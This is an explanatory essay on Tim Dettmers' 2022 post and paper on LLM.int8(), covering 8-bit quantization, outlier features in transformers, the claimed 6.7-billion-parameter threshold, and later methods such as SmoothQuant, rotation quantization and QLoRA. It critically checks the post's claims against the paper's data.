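# Tim Dettmers' 2022 post "LLM.int8() and Emergent Features"

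## The post and the ideas it relies on

*LLM.int8() and Emergent Features* (2022) is a blog post by Tim Dettmers about how to run very large language models on less hardware, and about an oddity he found inside those models. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. By 2022, the biggest ones were too large for the memory of the machines most university researchers had. Dettmers, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington, had found a way to store and multiply a model's numbers at half their usual size without making its predictions worse. He did most of this work as a visitor at Facebook AI Research, Meta's research laboratory. The first version of the technical paper came out on 15 August 2022, and the post followed two days later. The paper then appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, under the title *GPT3.int8()*.

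A handful of positions in a model's internal tables hold values many times larger than nearly all the others. Dettmers came to think that these positions change how a model works once it has more than about 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training).

That summer he had tried two pitches for the paper on people at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. One was about quantization, which means storing or multiplying numbers in a format with fewer bits, so that they are rounded more coarsely. The other was about the large values and what they do to transformers, the networks behind almost all large language models. Dettmers concluded that quantization research is like printers, in that nobody cares about printers but "everybody is happy if printers do their job". So he kept the quantization part of the post short, under the heading of "mandatory" details, and gave most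 of the space to the large values. Readers who only wanted to use the software could turn to a companion post by his collaborator Younes Belkada, *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022). Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and maintains a popular library for running them, published it the same day.

Dettmers calls the paper's claims "highly robust" and the post "a more speculative version". He takes three findings from the paper: the large values emerge gradually as a model's predictions improve, they grow quickly once all layers share them, and their number is "strictly proportional" to a measure of prediction error. (The last misstates the paper, where the number rises whenever the error falls, but not necessarily in proportion.) He left the remaining findings out of the paper because he could not verify them robustly, and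 he asks readers to take them "with a grain of salt". They include his account of what the large values are for and most of his claims about how layers change in models above 6.7 billion parameters.

Dettmers does not label each claim as published or unverified, and the two kinds sometimes appear together. His list of what happens past the threshold includes the growth of the large values, which comes from the paper, and how many weights one can safely delete, which does not. He advises other researchers, without hedging, that there are two types of transformer and that results from one should not be applied to the other. This advice relies at least as much on the unverified findings as on the published ones.

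### Tables and running sums

A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a row of numbers. These rows form the hidden state, a table with one row per token and one column per hidden dimension. The number of columns is fixed for a given model. BERT-base, a small Google model from 2018 that learned to fill in missing words, has 768. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that even a short sentence produces a table of about 40,000 entries in LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. A column keeps its place from layer to layer, so "dimension 1415" of a model refers to the same column in every layer. Dettmers calls such a column a feature.

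The table passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Sun and colleagues write this as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)),

where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is everything the layer computes. That covers attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Written out over all the layers, the final table is the starting table plus the sum of every layer's output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers only ever add to it, a very large number that an early layer writes will persist until a later layer cancels it, a point that *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) uses to explain why extreme values survive through the middle of a model.

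Most of the arithmetic inside a layer is matrix multiplication. Each number in the output is computed by multiplying a row of the hidden state by a column of the layer's weights, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The row [2, −1, 60] and the column [3, 4, 0.1] give 6 − 4 + 6 = 8. The third weight contributes as much as the first because it is multiplied by 60. If it were rounded to 0, the result would drop from 8 to 2. Dettmers treats the whole multiplication as a set of independent row-by-column products, and his 8-bit method builds on that independence.

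To see whether rounding has hurt a model, researchers usually look first at perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token_i)).

A model that always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better. Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.47 for LLaMA2-7B on a standard set of Wikipedia articles.

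### Sixteen bits, eight bits and rounding

In 2022 people normally ran large models in 16-bit numbers. The common format, FP16, uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the digits, much like scientific notation, so its steps are very fine near zero and coarser further out, up to a maximum of roughly 65,000. A variant, BF16, uses eight bits for the exponent and seven for the digits, which gives it a wider range but less precision. The 8-bit integer format, Int8, is far cruder, with only 256 evenly spaced whole numbers from −128 to 127, but it halves the memory needed by storing each parameter in one byte instead of two. By Hugging Face's calculation, the 176 billion parameters of the open model BLOOM take 352 gigabytes at two bytes each, which at the time required eight top-end graphics processors at about $15,000 each.

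A model's numbers are mostly small fractions, so they need rescaling before they can go into whole numbers. The simplest recipe is absmax scaling. Find the largest absolute value in a group of numbers, divide the whole group by it so that everything lies between −1 and 1, multiply by the top of the new range, and round:

q = round(127 · x / max|x|).

To recover the originals, approximately, one runs the steps backwards.

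Dettmers illustrates this with two toy formats. One can hold the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the other only 0, 2 and 4. He converts the vector [3, 1, 2, 3] from the first to the second and back again.

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Start | 3, 1, 2, 3 |
| Divide by the largest value, 3 | 1, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| Multiply by 4, the top of the small format | 4, 1.33, 2.67, 4 |
| Round to the nearest of 0, 2 and 4 | 4, 2, 2, 4 |
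| Divide by 4 and multiply by 3 | 3, 1.5, 1.5, 3 |
| Round to whole numbers, halves upward | 3, 2, 2, 3 |

The second entry changed from 1 to 2. The post gives [3, 0, 2, 3] instead, because Dettmers rounded 1.33 down to 0 although 2 is nearer. A reader called awfidius pointed this out in a comment on 31 August 2022. Dettmers thanked awfidius on 6 September, but the old figures stayed in the text. The example still shows that quantization loses information, and the corrected version arguably shows it better, because 1 and 2 become the same number and no rounding rule can then recover both. This kind of loss recurs in layer after layer of a model, and the errors can build up.

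Real Int8 has a much finer grid and does well on ordinary numbers. Hugging Face works through a vector of eight numbers that includes 1.2, −4.3, 0.8 and the largest, 5.4. The scaling factor is 127 / 5.4, or about 23.5, so those four become 28, −101, 19 and 127, and neighbouring grid points stand for values only about 0.04 apart. Replacing the 5.4 with 60, which is about the size Dettmers reports for the large values in a model with 13 billion parameters, makes all the other numbers in the vector less precise. The four become 3, −9, 2 and 127, and the gap between grid points grows to 0.47. The 0.8 comes back as 0.94, and anything smaller than about 0.24 would come back as zero.

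### Outliers before 2022

An outlier feature is a hidden dimension whose values are far larger than the rest for most tokens and in many layers. The 2022 paper counted a dimension as an outlier feature only if its values reached a magnitude of 6 or more in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. A massive activation, by contrast, is a single extreme value at one token and one dimension, often at the first token of the text. Sun and colleagues, who named massive activations, looked for both in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They found 10 outlier features in the first model and 25 in the second, none in a dimension that held a massive activation. Massive activations still occur, and in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced them in 12 public models with between 1.2 and 397 billion parameters.

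Other researchers had noticed unusually large dimensions before Dettmers. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran 10,000 sentences from each of two datasets through BERT-base and found that dimension 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of all token vectors. In RoBERTa-base, Facebook's retrained version of BERT, dimension 588 held the largest value in every vector. They suspected that the cause was the positional embeddings, which encode each token's place in the sentence, so they trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without them. The outliers disappeared in the version without them, but that version barely worked, with a perplexity of 354 against 4.3 for the other. The outliers may therefore have disappeared because the model lacked positional embeddings or because it generally failed to learn, and the test cannot distinguish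 the two.

The next year, *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) showed how much a model depends on such dimensions. The normalization step at the end of each layer rescales every dimension by a learned weight, and the researchers looked for dimensions with abnormally large weights. BERT-base had two, numbers 308 and 381. Setting their 48 parameters to zero, out of the model's 110 million, cut its score on a sentence-similarity test by 44 points, from 88.8. Zeroing random pairs of dimensions made no difference. The researchers saw a similar effect in GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator from 2019. But when they removed the two dimensions from BERT-base before its final training on each task, it lost less than 3 points, so it could learn to work without them.

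The two studies report different outlier positions for BERT, but these positions appear to vary by chance between copies of the model. Kovaleva and colleagues found outliers in different positions in copies of BERT-base from different repositories, and Luo and colleagues got new positions when they trained from a new random initialization. For RoBERTa-base, however, separate teams found the same pair of positions, 77 and 588.

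Linguists often compare two words by the angle between their vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that in XLNet, another model of the period, one dimension out of 768 accounted for over 99% of the average similarity between random words. That dimension had a mean of 180 in the last layer, where the others averaged about −0.08. Yet the dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions. This seems at odds with the 44-point drop. The difference may partly come from the tests, since Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a dimension in one late layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed it in every layer.

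The link to quantization was also known. In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort converted BERT to 8 bits, and its average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, fell from 83.1 to 71.0. Converting only the weights did no harm; the loss came from converting the hidden state. When they left one sum in each layer unrounded, the one after the feed-forward network, accuracy on one of the tests rose from 43% to 83%, close to the original 85%. A few dimensions of that sum held the outliers. Three months before the post, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the removal experiment on BERT with similar results and found that the size of the outliers correlated with how common a token was in the training text.

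Nobody had tracked how the outliers change as models grow. Dettmers and his co-authors measured text-generating models from 125 million parameters, slightly more than BERT-base's 110 million, to 13 billion. They found that the large dimensions spread as models grew, until every layer had them at about 6.7 billion parameters. Ordinary 8-bit conversion also began to fail at that size. By treating those few dimensions separately, they could convert a model of 175 billion parameters with no measurable loss.

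## How the 8-bit method works, and how bitsandbytes and QLoRA use it

Dettmers shows the damage with one row of a hidden state containing nine ordinary numbers and one outlier, −67. Absmax scaling uses the −67 to set the scale for the whole row, so neighbouring grid points are 67/127, or about 0.53, apart. The table shows each number converted to 8 bits and back, first with the −67 in the row and then without it.

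| Original | Returned, with the −67 | Returned, without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.23 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| −0.38 | −0.53 | −0.38 |
| −0.28 | −0.53 | −0.28 |
| −0.29 | −0.53 | −0.28 |
| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| −67.0 | −67.0 | (left out) |

Three of the numbers have been rounded to zero, and five others have all become the same size. Dettmers writes that a few layers of such errors leave "pure noise". Without the −67, the largest value is −2.11, the step shrinks to 2.11/127 (about 0.017), and the other nine numbers come back almost unchanged. Dettmers counts one error at two decimal places, −0.28 for −0.29, though his output contains a second, 0.33 for 0.34. The mean error is 0.12 with the outlier and about 0.003 without it. His figure of 0.015 is an average over rows without outliers in general.

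### Scales for rows, outliers in columns

The remedy in Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, the preprint of the conference paper, has two parts. The first, vector-wise quantization, gives the rounding more scales to work with. To multiply a hidden state X by weights W in 8 bits, a program scales and rounds both, multiplies the whole numbers, and undoes the scaling at the end. With a single scale for all of X, one outlier anywhere coarsens every number in the table. Vector-wise quantization uses a separate scale a_i for each row of X and b_j for each column of W, each equal to 127 divided by the largest absolute value in that row or column:

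C_ij ≈ (1 / (a_i · b_j)) · Σ_h round(a_i · X_ih) · round(b_j · W_hj).

The sum runs over the hidden dimensions h. Neither scale depends on h, so both factor out of the sum, and the program rescales each output number once.

An outlier in one token's row now reduces the precision of only that row. This isn't enough, because outlier features appear in the same columns across many tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they affect about three quarters of all tokens, so most rows contain a large value like the −67 and are quantized with a coarse step.

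Giving each column of X a scale instead would preserve almost all of the accuracy. In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) simulated this on OPT-66B, an open model from Meta. Its average accuracy on four language tests was 69.5% in 16-bit, 69.4% with one scale per column, and 32.9% with one scale per token. But a column scale depends on h, so it can't be moved outside the sum. The program would have to rescale numbers in the middle of the multiplication, which the fast integer circuits on graphics processors can't do efficiently.

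The second part of the method, mixed-precision decomposition, gets around this by splitting the sum. Let O be the set of hidden dimensions that hold at least one value of magnitude 6 or more. Then

C ≈ Σ_(h in O) X_h W_h + S · Σ_(h not in O) X̂_h Ŵ_h,

where X_h is a column of the hidden state, W_h is the matching row of weights, the hats mark numbers in 8 bits, and S undoes the scaling. The program looks through X for columns with outliers and multiplies them by their weights in 16-bit. It sends everything else through vector-wise 8-bit multiplication, converts that result back to 16-bit, and adds the two. Take the row [2, −1, 60] and the column [3, 4, 0.1] from the example of matrix multiplication above. The 60 × 0.1 = 6 goes through the 16-bit path and 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 through the 8-bit path, and they add up to 8 as before. The 8-bit path now takes its scale from the 2 and not from the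 60.

Dettmers and his co-authors set the threshold at 6 after finding that perplexity stopped getting worse once they treated every dimension with values that large as an outlier. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, at most seven dimensions met the threshold, so over 99.9% of the values were still processed in 8-bit.

The input partly determines which dimensions contain outliers, so the program cannot identify in advance which weights it will need in 16-bit. Dettmers' open-source library, bitsandbytes, has not needed a 16-bit copy of the weights since version 0.31.0, according to its changelog. It can convert the weights it needs back from 8-bit, and in an example from Hugging Face a weight of 0.0031 comes back as 0.0028. The software therefore keeps the outliers in 16-bit but multiplies them by weights that have been rounded to 8 bits. The changelog reports no loss of quality from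 this.

### Accuracy, memory and speed

Dettmers and colleagues measured perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text, for models of several sizes.

| Method | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, absmax with one scale per table | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit, zeropoint | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| 8-bit, vector-wise | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
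| 8-bit, row-wise with decomposition | 14.65 | 13.25 | 12.46 |
| 8-bit, full method | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With plain absmax or vector-wise scales, the 13-billion-parameter model predicts text worse than the 6.7-billion one. With the full method, the 13-billion model's score matches the 32-bit score to two decimal places, and the scores for the two smaller models in the table are within 0.06 of their 32-bit scores.

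Dettmers writes that neither part of the method is sufficient alone. This is clearly true of vector-wise scales, but decomposition comes much closer. At 13 billion parameters, it reaches a perplexity of 12.46 even with row-wise quantization, which scales the weights more coarsely. The finer weight scales matter more in small models. At 125 million parameters, they lower perplexity from 30.76 to 25.83, compared with 25.65 in 32-bit.

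Zeropoint quantization, in the third row, shifts the numbers as well as scaling them. This helps because the values in an outlier dimension usually all have the same sign, so absmax leaves much of its grid unused on the other side of zero. The advantage disappears once decomposition removes the outliers.

The team compared the OPT models' average accuracy on the same four tests that Xiao and colleagues used. With vector-wise quantization alone, the largest models did no better than guessing, while the full method kept the 16-bit accuracy from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Hugging Face published separate scores, in which the largest accuracy gap between the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of OPT-175B was 0.7 percentage points, on a test with a standard error of 1.25. For BLOOM, only one difference exceeded the standard error, and it favored the 8-bit model.

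A model with 175 billion parameters takes 350 GB in 16-bit and 175 GB in 8-bit. Eight RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards with 24 GB each, hold 192 GB, which leaves 17 GB for the 8-bit model's hidden states and other working data. In 16-bit, the largest OPT model that such a server could run had 66 billion parameters. For BLOOM, the method reduced memory use by a measured factor of 1.96, which brings 352 GB down to about 180 GB. The factor is slightly below 2 because the method converts only the feed-forward and attention projection weights, not parts such as the token embeddings.

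The 8-bit method is often slower than 16-bit. Integer multiplication is fast, but the program must also find the outliers, scale and round the rest, run a second multiplication and combine the results. Dettmers and his co-authors timed one large feed-forward multiplication at the sizes used in the GPT-3 family. The full method ran at 0.14 times the speed of 16-bit for the smallest model, 0.64 times at 2.7 billion parameters, 0.86 at 6.7 billion, 1.22 at 13 billion and 1.81 at 175 billion. (Their introduction mentions speedups from 6.7 billion upward, but this benchmark shows a slowdown at that size.) The gain disappears when a whole model is run, because much of the time is spent on other work, such as passing data between cards. They found 8-bit BLOOM about as fast as the 16-bit version or slightly slower, and Hugging Face found it 15% to 23% slower. With T5-3B, a small Google model, the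 time per token rose from 45 to 312 milliseconds. The developers cut that to 173 within a day, still nearly four times the original. I would not give this result much weight, because a model that small usually fits in memory without the 8-bit method.

### Moving the outliers or spreading them out

Xiao and colleagues, at MIT and NVIDIA, thought that decomposition was too awkward for the hardware and looked for a way to keep everything in 8 bits. They observed that weights are easy to round and activations (the numbers that flow into a layer, here the hidden state) are hard, so some of the difficulty could move from one to the other. SmoothQuant divides each column j of the hidden state by a factor s_j and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same factor. The product stays the same. The factor is

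s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α),

where α controls how much of the difficulty moves.

Suppose an outlier column reaches 64, an ordinary column reaches 1, and the weights for both reach 0.25. With α = 0.5, the outlier column gets s = 8/0.5 = 16 and the ordinary one gets s = 1/0.5 = 2. Their maxima become 4 and 0.5, so the outlier is now only 8 times as large as the ordinary one instead of 64 times. The maxima of their weights, which were equal, now also differ by a factor of 8. Moving all of the difficulty into the weights ruins accuracy, and so does leaving it in the activations. An α of 0.5 worked for OPT and BLOOM, while GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model with more outliers, needed 0.75.

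The team estimated the factors once, from 512 sample sentences, and folded most of them into the model's parameters ahead of time. The model then ran up to 1.56 times as fast as in 16-bit, using half the memory, with negligible loss of accuracy. The drawback is the calibration step, which Dettmers' method does not need because it detects outliers anew in each input.

*DFRot* (2024), a later paper on quantization, points out that SmoothQuant only transfers outliers to the weights, and that no good balance may exist when the outliers are very large. Rotation methods spread each outlier over many dimensions. They multiply the hidden state by an orthogonal matrix, which changes each row's direction but not its length, and apply the reverse rotation to the weights so that the two cancel. A common choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. In four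 dimensions it can turn the row [60, 1, −1, 0] into [30, 29, 31, 30]. With 4,096 dimensions, a lone value of 60 contributes only 60/√4096, or about 0.94, to each dimension, so the grid no longer has to stretch to cover it.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used rotation to put weights, activations and the stored attention data for earlier tokens into 4 bits. Llama-2-70B kept 99% of its accuracy on tests with no examples in the prompt, and its perplexity rose by at most 0.47. The paper reports no loss for the Llama-2 models at 6 and 8 bits, using simple rounding and no calibration data. LLM.int8() needed a separate 16-bit path to avoid loss at 8 bits. In 2025, OSTQuant, like SpinQuant before it, trained the rotation matrix instead of drawing it at random, which improved results significantly according to *DFRot*.

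### The method in bitsandbytes

The 2022 method is still in use, mostly because it is so easy to apply. It is part of bitsandbytes, a library that began with 8-bit optimizers, which update a model's weights during training. Bitsandbytes provides replacements for a model's ordinary linear layers, and Hugging Face's Transformers library swaps them in as the model loads. A user adds one setting, load_in_8bit, and needs no calibration data or retraining. The final layer, which turns the hidden state into word probabilities, stays at its native precision because the developers got more stable results that way.

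Users can also set the outlier threshold. Hugging Face's *bitsandbytes* guide recommends 6 as a default and suggests a lower value for less stable cases, such as small models or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data). Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, also defaults to 6.

Version 0.45.0 of bitsandbytes rebuilt much of the 8-bit code and extended it to NVIDIA's H100 data-centre processors. According to the release notes, bitsandbytes' *0.45.0*, throughput on three earlier generations rose by 60% to 85%, so the speeds from 2022 are out of date. According to bitsandbytes' *Releases*, version 0.48.0 added official support for Intel graphics processors and Gaudi accelerators, and 0.49.0 added experimental packages for AMD and a slow first version for Macs. Version 0.48.0 also made some models already saved in 8-bit give poor results, which 0.48.1 fixed.

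Version 0.50.2 of bitsandbytes, from August 2026, runs LLM.int8() on processors from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple, although the Apple code is not yet well optimized. On NVIDIA hardware, the 8-bit method requires the Turing generation (the RTX 20 series) or newer, according to Hugging Face's *Installation Guide*, while 4-bit storage also works on the older Pascal cards. The bitsandbytes project page still lists LLM.int8() as one of three main features, along with the optimizers and QLoRA.

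### From 8-bit arithmetic to 4-bit storage

Four months after the post, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) took up a different question in *The case for 4-bit precision*: how to get the most accurate model from a fixed amount of memory. For example, they asked whether a model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits is more accurate than one with 60 billion at 4 bits, which takes up the same amount of memory. They rounded only the weights and left the hidden state in 16-bit.

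"The case for 4-bit precision" reports more than 35,000 experiments on models from 19 million to 176 billion parameters, with weights of 3 to 8 bits. For the same total number of bits, a larger model at 4 bits was almost always more accurate than a smaller model at higher precision. At 3 bits the trend reversed, and the largest OPT and Pythia models dropped to near-random accuracy. BLOOM-176B was the one exception, performing slightly but not significantly better at 3 bits than at 4.

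Most of the refinements they tried did not help enough to justify the extra memory, but small blocks did. The program divides the weights into blocks of, say, 64 and scales each block by its own maximum, instead of using one scale for a whole column. A large weight then reduces the precision of at most 63 others. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 16/64 = 0.25 bits per weight. For the Pythia models, going from blocks of 1,024 to blocks of 64 helped almost as much as adding a bit per weight.

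Treating outliers separately worked less well. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer first tried to reuse the threshold from LLM.int8() but found it "unreliable", because the hidden state in OPT models spreads out in later layers and a fixed cut-off flags too many dimensions. They then identified outliers by the standard deviation of the weights that produce each dimension, which is up to 20 times larger for outliers than for other dimensions. Keeping the 2% of dimensions with the largest standard deviation in 16-bit made the 3-bit models stable, but they still did worse than 4-bit models of the same total size, so the central technique of LLM.int8() was no longer worthwhile for rounding weights alone.

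*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, May 2023) applied these lessons to fine-tuning. Ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of Meta's LLaMA-65B takes more than 780 GB of memory, or about 12 bytes per parameter, because training has to store gradients and the optimizer's running averages along with the weights. QLoRA reduced this to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single professional GPU.

They did it by freezing the original weights W in 4 bits and training only small additions called low-rank adapters. For a layer with input X, the output becomes

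Y = X · dequant(W) + s · X · L₁ · L₂,

where dequant converts the weights back to 16-bit, s is a fixed number, and L₁ and L₂ are the adapters. L₁ is tall and narrow, L₂ short and wide. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 16.8 million entries, while a pair of adapters 16 columns and 16 rows across has about 131,000. Training sends its corrections back through the frozen weights but changes only the adapters. The team had to attach adapters to every linear layer to match full fine-tuning; the usual practice of adapting only two of the attention matrices fell short.

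The frozen weights use 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), a format the team designed. Four bits allow only 16 values. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so evenly spaced values would waste several on the sparse ends of the range. NF4 takes its 16 values from the quantiles of a normal distribution, so each should be used about equally often. The values are close together near zero and further apart at the ends, and one of them is exactly zero. The program divides each block of 64 weights by the block's largest absolute value, then replaces each result with the nearest of the 16 values. Across models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, mean perplexity was 27.41 with NF4, compared with 34.34 with evenly spaced 4-bit integers.

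Blocks this small need many scales. At 32 bits each they add 32/64 = 0.5 bits per parameter. The team therefore quantized the scales too, a step they call double quantization. They stored each scale in 8 bits and gave every 256 scales one shared 32-bit scale of their own:

8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) ≈ 0.127 bits per parameter.

For a model with 65 billion parameters, this saves about 3 GB. A third technique, paged optimizers, moves the optimizer's stored values to the computer's main memory when the card runs out of room, as it can with long texts. These methods did not measurably hurt the results. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models of four sizes on two datasets and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The average score was 53.1% with NF4 and 53.0% with 16-bit weights.

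QLoRA has no separate 16-bit path for outliers because it never quantizes the hidden state. It stores weights in 4 bits, converts them to BF16 when a layer needs them, and multiplies in 16-bit. BF16 gives each number its own exponent, so a −67 in the hidden state doesn't reduce the precision of the values around it. Outliers are a problem for LLM.int8() only because it multiplies in 8 bits, which requires rounding both the hidden state and the weights to 8-bit integers.

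Whether NF4 or LLM.int8() is faster depends partly on how many texts the model writes at once. When it writes one at a time, the processor spends most of its time loading weights, and smaller weights load faster. In the benchmarks for bitsandbytes 0.45.0, the model Qwen 2.5 14B produced 39 tokens a second with NF4 and 15 with LLM.int8() on a consumer card. With eight texts at once, both methods produced about 111 tokens a second, probably because each loaded weight was then used in eight multiplications and the time spent on arithmetic began to matter. On an H100 running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, LLM.int8() was consistently faster than NF4 with eight or more texts.

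## The outlier features and the 6.7-billion-parameter threshold

To study how outlier features change as models grow, Dettmers and colleagues counted the dimensions with values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. Values in other dimensions usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5.

The 6 came from the quantization experiments. The two percentages are more arbitrary: the researchers set them so that the rule would find exactly one outlier feature in their smallest model. That model appears to be the smallest GPT-2, whose single outlier occurs in exactly 25% of layers and at 6% of positions. (The paper gives the model's size as 125 million parameters, but its Fairseq model of that size has two outliers.)

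They applied the rule to four versions of GPT-2, five models Meta trained with its Fairseq software, and GPT-J, from the open research group EleutherAI. The models came from three software frameworks, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to explain the outliers. The last column below gives the median magnitude of each model's most common outlier.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median magnitude |
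| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | 6 |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
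| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

Between the models with 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outlier features jumps from 65% to 100%, and the share of positions affected jumps from 35% to 75%. These figures come from the paper's text and differ slightly from those in its table. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions.

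To test whether the models need these dimensions, the researchers set them to zero before the hidden state entered the attention layers. Attention divides 100% among the tokens, and the top token's share fell from about 40% to about 20% on average. When they passed the altered hidden states through the rest of the model, perplexity rose by 600% to 1000%. A 600% rise would take the 6.7-billion model from 13.3 to about 93. When they zeroed seven random dimensions as a control, perplexity rose by 0.1%. Random dimensions hold small values, though, so zeroing them removes much less from each sum. The control confirms that the models depend on the outliers, but it doesn't show what the models use the outliers for.

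Models depend on outlier features even below the 6.7-billion-parameter threshold. In the smallest GPT-2, zeroing the one outlier dimension cut the top token's probability from 45% to 19%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, zeroing the outliers cut it from 37% to 16%.

### Size, perplexity and two families of models

The spread of outliers to every layer looks sudden when plotted against the number of parameters, since it happens with an increase of only 12%. Dettmers and his co-authors see a smooth exponential rise in outliers as perplexity falls. The plots differ because perplexity depends on the amount and quality of the training text as well as on model size. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters is larger than the 1.3-billion-parameter Fairseq model, but it predicts text much worse and has half as many outlier features.

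The number of outlier features follows perplexity well. It never falls as perplexity improves, although the paper's "strictly monotonic" is too strong, because four consecutive models each have two outlier features. The share of layers affected follows perplexity less well. It barely changes as perplexity improves from 15.9 to 13.8, then rises by 38 percentage points as perplexity improves by another half point. The change is therefore fairly abrupt whether plotted against model size or perplexity, and ten models are too few to tell an exponential curve from a step.

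A more serious problem is that the two models on either side of the jump come from different families. The 6-billion model is GPT-J, which EleutherAI trained with different software, on different text and with a slightly different architecture, any of which could have contributed to the jump. The next Fairseq model below 6.7 billion parameters has 2.7 billion, with outliers in 52% of layers and at 18% of positions. Outliers therefore increase greatly somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion, but the data don't show exactly where, and the sharp threshold just above 6 billion is an artefact of comparing two families. The rise isn't steady either, since the 2.7-billion model has outliers in fewer layers and at far fewer positions than the 1.3-billion one.

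The quantization results don't clearly show a threshold at 6.7 billion parameters either. The paper's perplexities for 8-bit models all come from the Fairseq family, in which vector-wise conversion without the 16-bit path seriously damages only the 13-billion-parameter model. It adds slightly less to perplexity at 6.7 billion (0.83) than at 1.3 billion (0.91). Accuracy did start to fail at 6.7 billion in the OPT models.

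### What the post adds

Dettmers interprets these measurements as layers learning to coordinate. In models with 125 million parameters, outliers appear in the inputs to attention. Between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, they spread to the feed-forward layers, but the dimension that holds them can change between layers or from one batch of text to the next. Between 2.7 and 6 billion, about 60% of layers have outliers in the same dimension, and at 6.7 billion all of them do. The second stage is doubtful, because *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the same dimensions hold outliers in GPT2-Medium, which has 345 million parameters, whatever text it receives.

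One change the post lists past the threshold is that outliers get larger, from about 15 in a 6-billion-parameter model to about 60 at 13 billion and about 95 in OPT-66B. The last increase is small for a model five times the size, so Dettmers infers that the fast growth is temporary. But the figure of 15 again comes from GPT-J, which is outside the Fairseq family. Within that family, the median outlier shrinks from 23 to 16 between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, then grows to 40 and 58 in larger models. The Fairseq models therefore show the late growth without a slow build-up before it.

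Dettmers also says that attention becomes very sparse, with a few tokens receiving almost all of it. When a reader asked how sparse, he answered that sparsity can reach 99%, though it stays at 40% for some texts. The paper did not measure sparsity directly. Its closest figure is the top token's average share of attention, which is 35% at 6.7 billion parameters and 37% at 13 billion, lower than the 45% at 2.7 billion and the 55% in GPT-J. These figures don't support the claim, but they don't refute it either, because a handful of other tokens could still receive the rest.

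Dettmers also expects large models to be more stable and believes that one could train them in fewer than 8 bits. The paper, however, suggests that ordinary 16-bit training becomes less stable beyond 6.7 billion parameters, because multiplying vectors full of values near 60 can exceed the format's maximum. The two views are compatible only if the training software treats the outliers separately, a condition the post states.

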